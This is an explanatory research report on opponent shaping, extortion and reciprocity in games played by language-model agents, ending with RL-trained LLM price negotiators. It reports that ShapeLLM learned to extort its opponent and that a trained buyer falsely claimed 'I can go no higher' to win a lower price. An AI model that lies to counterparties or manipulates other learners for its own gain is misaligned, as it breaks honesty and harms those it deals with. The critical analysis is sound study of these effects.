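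M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to adjust it between episodes. SHAPER, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), merges the two into a single recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (a running memory) from one step to the next. SHAPER keeps this state when an episode ends and resets it only after a series of episodes, called a trial. The network can therefore remember both the history of the current episode, which it needs for strategies like tit-for-tat, and the context from earlier episodes, which shows how the other agent has been changing.

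Khan and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why a shaper needs memory. A shaper that can't adapt during a trial has to play all three moves at random, because the other agent will learn to beat anything else. In a version of matching pennies that agents play by moving around a grid, a shaper without memory averaged 0.00 per episode against a naive learner, and SHAPER averaged 0.14. But in the coin game, the shaper without memory scored 5.44, higher than SHAPER's 4.63. Khan and colleagues conclude that the coin game is a poor test, because simple strategies are enough to shape a learner in it.

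### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted these methods to language models. A standard language model has no hidden state that lasts from one game to the next, so their method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt. Both players start from Gemma-2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues used, and each has its own adapter. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds:

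1. The models play an episode in five parallel games. On each move, a model writes a single token, such as C or D.
2. The opponent's prompt contains the payoffs and the moves from the previous round. The shaper's prompt also counts how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".
3. After the episode, PPO updates the opponent to raise its own return per episode. The shaper stays the same, and its counts carry over.
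4. After the fifth episode, PPO updates the shaper to raise its total reward over the whole trial.

The shaper's only evidence that the opponent is changing is the counts and the last round's moves, because it has no access to the opponent's parameters. Counts keep the prompt short but omit the order of events, so the shaper can't tell whether the opponent cooperated mostly at the start or at the end of the trial.

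After training, Garcia Segura and colleagues had each pair play 100 more games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round, with two naive learners as the baseline.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
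| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoffs changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The shaper averaged 3.86 more per round than its opponent. Since the largest possible gap is 4, it must have defected while its opponent cooperated in at least 96.5 per cent of rounds. It reached this point gradually. Both models cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and slowly reduced it again.

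The result in Chicken is less surprising. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 5. Swerving is therefore the best response to a player who always goes straight. Each pair of naive learners settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, but which player went straight varied between runs. The shaper went straight early in training and got the outcome that favoured it in every run. Its opponent got the lower payoff even though swerving was its best response.

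In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. With a shaper, all the pairs hunted stag. Shaping can therefore help both players when they want the same outcome but have trouble reaching it.

For the result in the last row of the table, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it no longer gained by defecting against a cooperator. The opponent kept its original payoffs and still gained by defecting, but it learned to cooperate. This shows that a shaper whose payoffs favour mutual cooperation can bring it about. A shaper with the ordinary payoffs used the same method to take nearly everything. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but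 this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects, the same weakness that Piche and colleagues found.

### Why a learner can lose more than an extorted player

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some simple strategies in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes how a player can use such strategies to extort the other. According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, an extortionate strategy raises its user's payoff by χ points for every point the other player gains, where χ is at least 1.

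For example, under ShapeLLM's payoffs, a player who cooperates always loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If the extorter cooperates in a fraction x of rounds and the other player in a fraction y, their average payoffs are 1 + 3y − x and 1 + 3x − y. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other player cooperates and never after a defection. Over a long game x equals 0.6y, so the extorter gains 2.4y above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which is always three times the other player's gain of 0.8y. The other player still does best by always cooperating, which gives the extorter 3.4 and the other player 1.8.

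Replacing 0.6 with a lower probability r gives the extorter more, as long as r stays above 1/3. Below that, the other player has no reason to cooperate, because cooperating gains it (3r − 1)y. At the limit of 1/3, the extorter gets 3.67 and the other player gets 1. No strategy can get more than 3.67 from a player who responds optimally, because that player can always get at least 1 by defecting.

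| | Extorter or shaper | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Extortion with r = 0.6 | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| Limit of extortion | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 0.10 |

ShapeLLM's result is beyond the limit, so its opponent was not responding optimally. The opponent would have earned a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting.

In Lu and colleagues' M-FOS experiments, the naive learner averaged −2.14, although constant defection guarantees −2. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection. A single gradient step is too small to take the learner to its best response, so M-FOS can profit before the learner adapts. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that calculated a best response to each new policy, M-FOS's average payoff fell from −0.51 to −0.71,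 and its policy came close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy.

Policy-gradient learning has another weakness that probably contributed to ShapeLLM's result. An agent learns about defection only from rounds when it defects. For a policy with a single log-odds parameter, the average update is d(1 − d) times the advantage of defecting over cooperating, where d is the probability of defecting. If defecting earns 1 point more, the average update is 0.25 when d is 0.5 and about 0.01 when d is 0.01. Once an opponent almost always cooperates, a shaper can start defecting, and the opponent will be slow to learn to defect in return. This fits the gradual decline in the shaper's cooperation during training, though Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test the explanation.

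Some learning rules protect an agent from this kind of loss. A no-regret learner does at least as well in the long run as it would have by always playing the single best move. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) compares what an optimiser can earn against such a learner with the Stackelberg value, what a player can get by committing to a strategy and letting the other respond optimally. The optimiser can't beat this value in zero-sum games or in games where the learner has only two actions, but it can in some larger games if the learner mostly chooses whichever action has done best on average so far. Learners that meet a stricter standard, called no swap regret, limit the optimiser to roughly the Stackelberg value in every game, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) also explains.

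In matching pennies, ShapeLLM's opponent lost 0.99 a round, even though the Stackelberg value is zero and the opponent could have averaged zero by choosing at random. The experiment therefore shows how vulnerable a small model trained with PPO can be. A better learning rule might prevent much of this loss.

People also give in to extortion to some extent. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer strategies. When the games were long and people knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half of the extortionate computer players averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

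### Was the opponent shaped or just exploited?

A shaper also has more information than its opponent, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether that extra information alone explains its advantage. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. Both players still ended with a reward of 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and stayed near zero in matching pennies.

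Experiments in Chicken show that counts within an episode are not enough to produce the shaper's results. The better-informed learner initially averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but at the start of training it was already going straight while the other player swerved in 40 per cent of rounds. When the researchers changed the other player's move labels, the models' initial habits changed too, and the better-informed learner got 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00.

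The comparison with the control can't separate the effect of longer memory from that of a longer horizon. The learner's counts reset after each episode, and it also updated after each episode, whereas the shaper kept its counts and learned from the whole trial. A naive learner with counts covering the whole trial would have helped separate the two effects.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Garcia Segura and colleagues did not repeat the matches with a frozen shaper. They froze both models in their final evaluation, so it measures the models' policies at the end of training. It can't show how long the opponent would have kept cooperating if it had continued learning. There is still good reason to think shaping happened in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent trained with the same settings learned to defect against another naive learner.

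The evidence from matching pennies is weaker. The naive learners became predictable at the usual learning rate, so the researchers cut their rate to a tenth of that for this game. The shaper's learning rate was more than twice as high, so part of its success may have come from exploiting an opponent that adapted too slowly to counter it.

### How far the result carries

The effect changed little with the opponent's initial rate of cooperation. The researchers used different move labels to make the opponent initially cooperate about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, and shapers trained against these opponents averaged 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 in the prisoner's dilemma. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's average to 3.50 and raised the opponent's to 0.53. Listing the moves in reverse order made both models cooperate almost every time at the start, so defection never emerged in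 some runs until the researchers added a reward for trying both moves. They also adjusted the shaper's learning rate and other settings for different games and opponents, because results with default settings varied widely between runs.

All these results come from one 2-billion-parameter model playing against a copy of itself. Larger models may be better at shaping, harder to shape, or both. The models wrote only one token per move, with no reasoning and no messages. In conversation, a shaper could make promises or threats, and its opponent could ask why it had stopped cooperating. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to this by targeting another agent's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method improved play in simple games, but in hidden-role games its results depended heavily on the quality of the critic and the size of the updates.

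Another limit is that Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper only on the opponent it had trained with. They initialised both models once, at the start of training, so the shaper may have learned to manage only that opponent, over that one course of learning. Khan and colleagues drew a new co-player at the start of every trial, so SHAPER had to learn to influence learners it hadn't met.

Shaping also works only if the opponent learns from its games with the shaper. In ShapeLLM, all of the opponent's updates come from those games. A model with fixed parameters can't be shaped this way, and any one partner would have much less influence on a model that trains on conversations with many partners. None of these experiments measures how quickly the effect weakens as the shaper's share of the training data falls.

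A model with fixed parameters can still be exploited if it adapts during a game. Weis and colleagues froze a small sequence model that had learned to adapt to its opponent within an episode, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen model, using its adaptation to push it into unequal cooperation. Released language models also adapt to their prompts, so a similar strategy might work on them.

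### When both players can shape

A shaper's advantage depends on the other agent not shaping it in return. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found the same change from extortion to cooperation, but groups made up only of shapers did not reach full cooperation. They needed some naive learners among them, because playing against naive learners first pulled the shapers away from mutual defection. M-FOS training similarly starts with naive learners as opponents and gradually replaces them with other shapers.

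Lee and colleagues' shaper also cooperates with copies of itself, in 93.4 per cent of rounds. This is weaker evidence that self-interest leads shapers to cooperate, because its training in those games rewarded the average of both players' payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired their language-model shapers only with naive learners, so it is unknown whether two such shapers would cooperate with each other.

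## Training agents to reciprocate

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers that mostly gained at their opponents' expense. Piche and colleagues instead wanted an agent that cooperates with cooperative partners and stops when a partner takes advantage of it. If the agent does this reliably, even a selfish partner does best by cooperating. Tit-for-tat does this in the prisoner's dilemma by copying the other player's last move, but it is less obvious what copying a move would mean in a game with messages and hidden hands. Piche and colleagues therefore trained the behaviour using Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues had introduced for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

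### The Advantage Alignment update

In GRPO, an agent's own advantage at turn t, A_t, determines whether training makes its move at that turn more or less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces A_t with

C_t = A_t + βγ × B_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …).

B_t is the other agent's advantage at the same turn, which is positive if the other agent did better than expected from that turn onward. The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own past advantages in the same game, with recent turns counting most. It is positive if the game has gone better than expected for the agent so far. β sets the weight of the added term, and β = 0 gives ordinary GRPO.

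Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that a cooperative move costs the agent something (A_t = −0.5) and helps the other agent (B_t = +1). If the only past advantage is +2, from the previous turn, the total is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × 2) = +1.12, so training reinforces the move. If the past advantage is −2, the total is −0.5 − 1.62 = −2.12, and training discourages the same move. The table adds a defecting move with the opposite effects (A_t = +0.5 and B_t = −1) and compares three kinds of training:

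| Past advantage | Move | Own reward only | Sum of both rewards | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.12 |
| +2 | Defect | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.12 |
| −2 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2.12 |
| −2 | Defect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +2.12 |

Selfish training favours defection in both situations, and training on the sum favours cooperation in both. Only Advantage Alignment favours different moves depending on how the game has gone.

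The added term directly trains the reciprocity that independent learners have little reason to develop. Once both agents reciprocate strongly enough, cooperating also raises an agent's own return, so A_t becomes positive. The first round has no past advantages, so the opening move depends only on the agent's own return.

### Where the added term comes from

Duque and colleagues derive the term from two assumptions about the other agent: it learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that move. The derivation then has three steps:

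1. If the other agent's moves depend on what they pay, the first agent can influence them by changing those payoffs. Its policy gradient therefore gains a term, approximately β times its own advantage at a turn times the gradient of Q for the move the other agent made.
2. The first agent can change the payoff of a past move only through what it does afterwards. The gradient of Q is therefore a sum over the first agent's later moves, each weighted by the other agent's advantage at that later turn.
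3. Collecting everything that applies to one particular move gives the other agent's current advantage times the sum of the first agent's past advantages.

In effect, the agent learns to reward the other agent's helpful moves and punish its harmful ones. The first step leaves out the normalising constant that makes the other agent's probabilities add up to one.

The formula needs only gradients of the agent's own log-probabilities, so it avoids the second derivatives that make LOLA impractical for language models. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a restrictive assumption about the policy's parameters, LOLA's update has a similar form, with products of the two agents' advantages. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, a run with Advantage Alignment took about as long as one with GRPO, for example 48 hours for Trust-and-Split.

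In the original experiments, small networks trained on 16-round prisoner's dilemmas learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. They also learned to cooperate in a negotiation game with the same split rule as Split No-Comm, without letting a constant defector exploit them. But training in the negotiation game was unstable, and Duque and colleagues report results for each agent's best checkpoint instead of its last.

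### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

Duque and colleagues prove that the term Advantage Alignment adds is zero at every Nash equilibrium, because all the moves a player makes there are equally good and so have an advantage of zero. They present this as a strength, since the method won't move agents away from a stable cooperative outcome. But it doesn't remove the bad equilibria either. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, and the term won't move them away from it, so the method has to work before agents settle into defection.

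Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, offer an explanation of how the added term can steer agents away from defection. Early in training, the critic lags behind the improving policy, so it underestimates returns and most advantages are positive. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, and the added term rewards helping the other agent almost regardless of what happened, much as training on the sum of the agents' rewards does. This bias fades as the critic catches up, but by then the agents may have left the region where training leads to defection.

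That explanation can't account for the results with language models. Piche and colleagues use no critic, and their baseline compares each game with the others from the same seed, so the advantages at any turn average exactly zero across those games. Qwen models do start with some cooperative habits, which might have the same effect, but no experiment has tested this.

### Results in cross-play

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each of their three games with eight random seeds, then froze the agents and paired them with different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma and Split No-Comm, these partners included scripts that always cooperate and scripts that always defect. Trust-and-Split involves messages, which the scripts can't exchange, so its cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, and its defectors were models trained on only their own payoff.

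In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. They came close to the full 3 points a round with each other and with the cooperator. Against the defector, they lost only the opening round. A tit-for-tat player gets 0 in that round and 1 in each of the other nine, averaging 0.9 points a round, compared with 1 for constant defection.

For Split No-Comm, the payoffs of the scripted players give a scale for judging the result. They follow from the rules, with ten items of each type. The cooperative script asks for everything it values more, nothing it values less and half of the rest:

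| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Defector and cooperator | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The trained agents averaged 109.8 with each other, or 86 per cent of what two cooperators earn. Two defectors earn 65 per cent of the cooperators' score, so the agents captured about 61 per cent of the possible gain over mutual defection. The average includes two seeds that stayed at the defectors' level. If those two earned 82.5, the other six averaged about 119 and captured roughly four fifths of the gain.

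The agents' payoff in Split No-Comm dropped only slightly against defectors, but they took more than their share against the unconditional cooperator. This falls short of the aim of cooperating with cooperators, though the method gives little reason to expect otherwise. Advantage Alignment teaches an agent to respond to incentives and create them, but not to be fair to partners who can't or won't defend themselves. The agent still gains by asking for more from a partner that never retaliates, and if every game goes equally well, the past advantages are near zero, so the term the method adds is also near zero.

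The agent's retaliation was also less regular in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues describe it as similar to grim trigger, with one defection sometimes leading to defection for the rest of the game. In one of their recorded games, however, the agent defected for two rounds after its partner defected, then went back to cooperating.

In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight agents learned to ask for almost all the coins with the winning hand and almost none with the losing hand, which gives the highest total payoff. They cooperated with each other and with the trained cooperators, and almost always defected against defectors. In one recorded game, the partner asked for all ten coins in round six despite valuing them less. The agent did the same in round seven. The partner gave up the coins in round eight, and the agent asked for none in round nine, when it held the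 losing hand.

Piche and colleagues also chatted with the trained agents and found that different ways of describing a hand did not confuse them. This informal check gives little evidence of how the agents would respond to partners who use messages to deceive.

### What the alignment term contributes

Piche and colleagues tested the added term by setting β to zero, which removes it. The remaining method, selfish training with a buffer of earlier opponents, ended near greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward was 2.96 with the term and 1.0 without it.

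The weight β needs careful tuning. Training ends in greedy play if β is too small, but if it is too large, the agent can be rewarded for doing badly, because negative past advantages multiplied by a negative advantage for the other agent give a positive product. In the worked example, an agent with negative past advantages gets a large reward for hurting its partner, even if this lowers its own return. Piche and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

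Duque and colleagues found a different problem with a high β in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. At β = 0.5, the agents picked greedily in most runs. At β = 1, they guarded their own bushes and did best in tests that included two greedy outsiders. At β = 2, they shared the bushes and earned the most as a group, but the same outsiders could exploit them.

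### Asking for tit-for-tat in the prompt

Prompting might produce a reciprocating agent with less compute than training. As a baseline, Piche and colleagues prompted a model to play tit-for-tat, stressing that following the strategy exactly is "crucial". For the prisoner's dilemma, the instruction is to copy the other player's last move.

The other prompts must first define cooperation. In Split No-Comm, cooperating means asking for all the items worth more to oneself, none of those worth more to the other player, and half of the rest. In Trust-and-Split, it also means being honest about one's hand, and the model must defect if the other player lied or took too much in the previous round. To detect a lie, the model has to compare the other player's earlier message with the hand revealed afterwards.

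Like Tennant and colleagues' rule-based reward, these prompts need a definition of cooperation. Advantage Alignment doesn't need one because it works from the effects of a move on both players' returns. It can therefore in principle find a form of cooperation that the developer hasn't thought of, but it needs a program that can score both players.

### Training a new agent against the reciprocator

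Testing an agent against a fixed set of partners can miss weaknesses. Testing tit-for-tat only against a constant defector, for example, wouldn't show that alternating between cooperation and defection sometimes earns more against it than steady cooperation. Piche and colleagues therefore trained a new agent, using ordinary GRPO on its own payoff, to search for weaknesses in the frozen reciprocators in Trust-and-Split. The new agent learned to cooperate and found no way to earn more by exploiting them.

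How much a reciprocator makes cooperation pay depends on the game. Suppose the reciprocator answers each unfair demand by asking for all ten coins in the next round. With the losing hand, the new agent can ask for everything and get five coins worth 1 point each, when cooperating would have earned it nothing. In the next round it has the winning hand half the time, and the reciprocator's demand then cuts its payoff from 100 to 50, an expected loss of 25. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

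25δ > 5, that is, δ > 0.2.

The corresponding threshold for tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma is 2/3. The new agent trained with a discount factor of 0.96, so cooperation was much better. The result is good evidence that a selfish learner can find the cooperative response, but a game with a larger temptation or a weaker punishment would be a harder test.

Piche and colleagues ran this test with the six reciprocators that had reached high joint payoffs. It therefore measures how well the learned strategy holds up when training succeeds, but not how likely a training run is to produce such a strategy.

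### Failed runs and other models

Two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play in Split No-Comm, and two in Trust-and-Split. In the prisoner's dilemma, one seed was unstable. The runs may have failed for a technical reason, since they developed the mismatch in token probabilities that also made the models' language drift. They could equally have settled into mutual defection first, where the alignment term has no effect. The published reward curves are not enough to decide between these explanations.

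A developer could discard the failed runs, because greedy agents are easy to recognise when they play against copies of themselves. A more serious limit is that the successful results come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the same settings failed on Olmo 3 7B. It is unknown how much retuning other models would need, or whether larger ones would be easier to train.

### More than two players

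All the language-model experiments have two players. Duque and colleagues extend the formula to larger groups by replacing B_t with the sum of the other players' advantages. In Commons Harvest, the best of their ten agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish reference agent scores 1. The best of the other methods scored 0.94.

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues applied the same formula to a simulation in which companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. They first made the climate spending 70 times more effective, because the original setting posed only a weak dilemma. Advantage Alignment then kept total wealth high with up to ten agents, while agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did worse when there were more than four. The comparison is not entirely even, because the Advantage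 Alignment agents shared parameters within each role and the selfish baselines did not.

The larger formula has a weakness that these average scores don't reveal. An agent's past advantages show that the game went badly, but not who was responsible. If one player defects in a seven-player game, the formula encourages the agent to withhold help from all six other players. This can't happen with two players, which is why Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, restrict their own method to two players.

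### Could rival developers meet the requirements?

The term B_t depends on the other agent's rewards, so the training program needs access to them. This is easy in self-play, because one developer runs both sides. Access to this information could give Advantage Alignment an unfair edge over ordinary PPO, so Duque and colleagues made item values public in their negotiation game.

Once deployed, an agent no longer needs the other side's rewards, because it acts only on the history of the game. A developer could therefore train its agent against copies of itself in a simulator, without asking rivals for anything. This works if the simulated payoffs resemble the rival agent's actual goals. An agent that has learned to reciprocate in Trust-and-Split might misjudge a partner whose goal isn't to collect coins, and none of these experiments tests such a mismatch.

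If two companies instead trained their agents against each other, they would have to report their rewards to each other, and each could gain by misreporting. In the worked example, a rival that multiplies its reported payoffs by ten raises B_t from 1 to 10 and the added term from 1.62 to 16.2. This has the same effect as making β ten times larger, and a high β can make an agent too generous. Rescaling all reports to a common range would correct the problem if the rival exaggerated every payoff by the same factor, but not if it exaggerated only some of them.

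Morri and colleagues avoid the exchange by having an agent estimate the other player's payoff, applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. The agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises its own expected return plus this estimate, and a hostile policy, which maximises its own expected return minus the estimate. It normally follows the cooperative policy, but switches to the hostile one for a fixed number of rounds when the partner's moves have reduced its payoff too much.

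In a prisoner's dilemma with a maximum joint score of 6 points a round, two selfish PPO learners together scored 2. A PPO learner and the switching agent together scored 5.99, even when both were still learning. Without the switch, the PPO learner scored 3.7 and the cooperative agent 0.7. The networks were small. Reversing the roles works only if both players have the same moves and the same kind of incentives, though their payoffs can differ. Role reversal would be a poor guide in a negotiation where the other side's priorities are unknown.

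Lee and colleagues use other agents' rewards only to train an update rule. The trained rule then adjusts an agent's policy from its own experience and payoffs. In two-move games, the rule produces one adjustment for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A conversation has far too many possible situations for this, so the rule has no direct equivalent for language models. The mixed training that Weis and colleagues used might be easier to transfer, because it requires only the agent's own reward and varied opponents, which a developer can generate without a rival's help. But Weis and colleagues, too, have tested their method only on small models.

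The rivals need not all adopt the same method, since a selfish learner can learn to cooperate with a reciprocator. Whether a developer would want to be the one who supplies the reciprocator is a game in its own right. With tit-for-tat as the reciprocator, average payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma are:

| Developer's agent | Rival plays tit-for-tat | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 0.9 |
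| Always defect | 1.4 | 1.0 |

When agents were trained on the sum of payoffs, a developer did better with a selfish agent whatever the rival chose. With reciprocators, the best choice depends on the rival's, as in Stag Hunt. Compared with a selfish agent, a reciprocator gains 1.6 points a round if the rival also reciprocates and loses 0.1 if the rival always defects, so it is the better choice when the chance of meeting another reciprocator is above about 6 per cent. A rival that always defects and has finished training will not change, but one that is still learning improves the odds further, though only if it plays enough training games against the reciprocator, or a similar agent, to learn that cooperating earns more points.

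## Learning to bargain over a price

In price bargaining, a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal, but the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. Each has a reservation price, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept, and usually neither knows the other's. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If the buyer's reservation price is b, the seller's is s and they agree on a price p, they share a surplus of b − s. The buyer gets (b − p)/(b − s) of it and the seller gets (p − s)/(b − s). If b is below s, no price suits both, and the right outcome is no deal.

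*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1. Any price in between leaves both better off, and $1.50 splits the gain evenly. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the price at which the product of the two sides' gains is largest. It assumes that both sides know both limits. When the limits are private, each side can gain by misstating its own, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary trading procedure can guarantee in general that every worthwhile deal goes through.

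Suppose a buyer who values an item at $100 can make one final offer, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. An offer of $80 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and gains the buyer $20, or $16 on average. An offer of $50 succeeds half the time and gains $50, or $25 on average, which is the highest average any offer can achieve. But the other half of the time, the buyer and seller miss a deal that would have helped them both. A model trained to maximise its own gain should therefore let some mutually beneficial deals fail, so a high deal rate is not in itself a sign of skill.

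### A reward built from both limits

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. (They are a different team from the one behind SPIRAL.) If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|, clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

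If the buyer's budget is $100 and the seller's cost is $60, a price of $70 earns the buyer a reward of 30/40 = 0.75. Paying $60 would earn 1, and paying $100 or making no deal would earn 0. A malformed reply or an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

In some negotiations the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, and the buyer does best to quit. With a budget of $50, a cost of $60 and a price of $65, for example, the formula gives −15/10, which the program clips to −1. Any deal in these negotiations gets exactly −1 because the seller never sells below cost, although Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as ranging from −1 to 0.

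Dividing by the gap between the limits makes cheap and expensive products count equally. The program needs both limits to compute the reward, but the buyer sees only its own. The reward does not depend on what the buyer says.

The seller is a frozen copy of the same Qwen model, and the program intercepts any reply that would make the seller sell below cost. A negotiation lasts at most six rounds, and in each round both sides write private reasoning, a message and a formal action such as an offer or an acceptance. In each training iteration, the buyer negotiates eight times over each of 64 products, and GRPO compares the eight results for each product. The products come from Amazon price histories, with 802 for training and 128 for testing.

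### Four phases of training

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Liu and colleagues divide what followed into four phases:

1. **Iterations 0–12.** The buyer learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. Within the first few iterations it almost stopped offering more than its budget.
2. **Iterations 12–20.** Opening offers became so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and negotiations were at their longest.
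3. **Iterations 20–30.** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
4. **Iterations 30–60.** Opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90 per cent.

The reward levelled off during the deadlock instead of collapsing, because better prices made up for lost deals. For example, a buyer earns an average reward of 0.36 whether it takes 40 per cent of the surplus in 90 per cent of negotiations or 60 per cent of the surplus in 60 per cent of negotiations.

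Liu and colleagues attribute the first phase to anchoring, the tendency of an opening price to pull the final price towards it. They attribute the fourth to persuasion, with the buyer talking the seller down over longer conversations. The results in their appendix fit the persuasion explanation less well, because in negotiations where a deal was possible, the number of turns peaked around iteration 20 and then settled at a lower level.

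### The trained buyer against other sellers

On the test products, the trained buyer scored 0.766, up from 0.013 before training. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, scored 0.402. The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 each closed about 92 per cent of deals, so the difference in their scores came from price. The trained buyer took 84 per cent of the surplus per deal, while GPT-5.4 took 44 per cent.

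The seller in that test was the model the buyer had trained against. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as the seller, and prompted the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge:

| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, GPT-5.4 as buyer | Deal rate, trained buyer (%) | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 as buyer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75.0 | 91.4 |
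| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 76.6 | 89.3 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73.2 | 63.7 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40.0 | 6.6 |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is from the paper's main text and the second from its appendix. The trained buyer ranks first whichever figure is used.

For games against the GPT-5.4 seller, the paper also reports a "bargained ratio", which should be the buyer's share of the surplus per completed deal. But the ratios given for the trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer are the same as their rewards, in both the main text and the appendix. Dividing reward by deal rate gives a share of about 54 per cent for the trained buyer and 20 per cent for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer got much better prices but lost a quarter of the deals.

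### "I can go no higher"

Liu and colleagues reproduce two negotiations over a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said truthfully that this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer earned nothing.

The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer a reward of 26/32.76 = 0.79.

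The buyer's statement was false, because it could have paid $26 more, though Liu and colleagues present it as persuasion. It seems to have worked, since the seller cited the buyer's supposed cap in its private reasoning as one reason to accept. The study does not measure honesty, so it can't show how often the buyer's better prices depended on false claims. The seller bluffed too, saying it couldn't accept $25 when that was above its cost.

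The example is weaker evidence of skill over several turns. The seller said in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30, and the buyer's later messages got it that price.

### Training the seller

Three months later, many of the same researchers trained a seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller has one item, three possible buyers and seven messages to divide among them. The buyers are frozen copies of the buyer trained in the earlier study. The reward for a sale is (price − cost)/(list price − cost), capped at 1. The seller gets 0 for no sale and −1 for breaking the rules, which includes offering to sell below cost.

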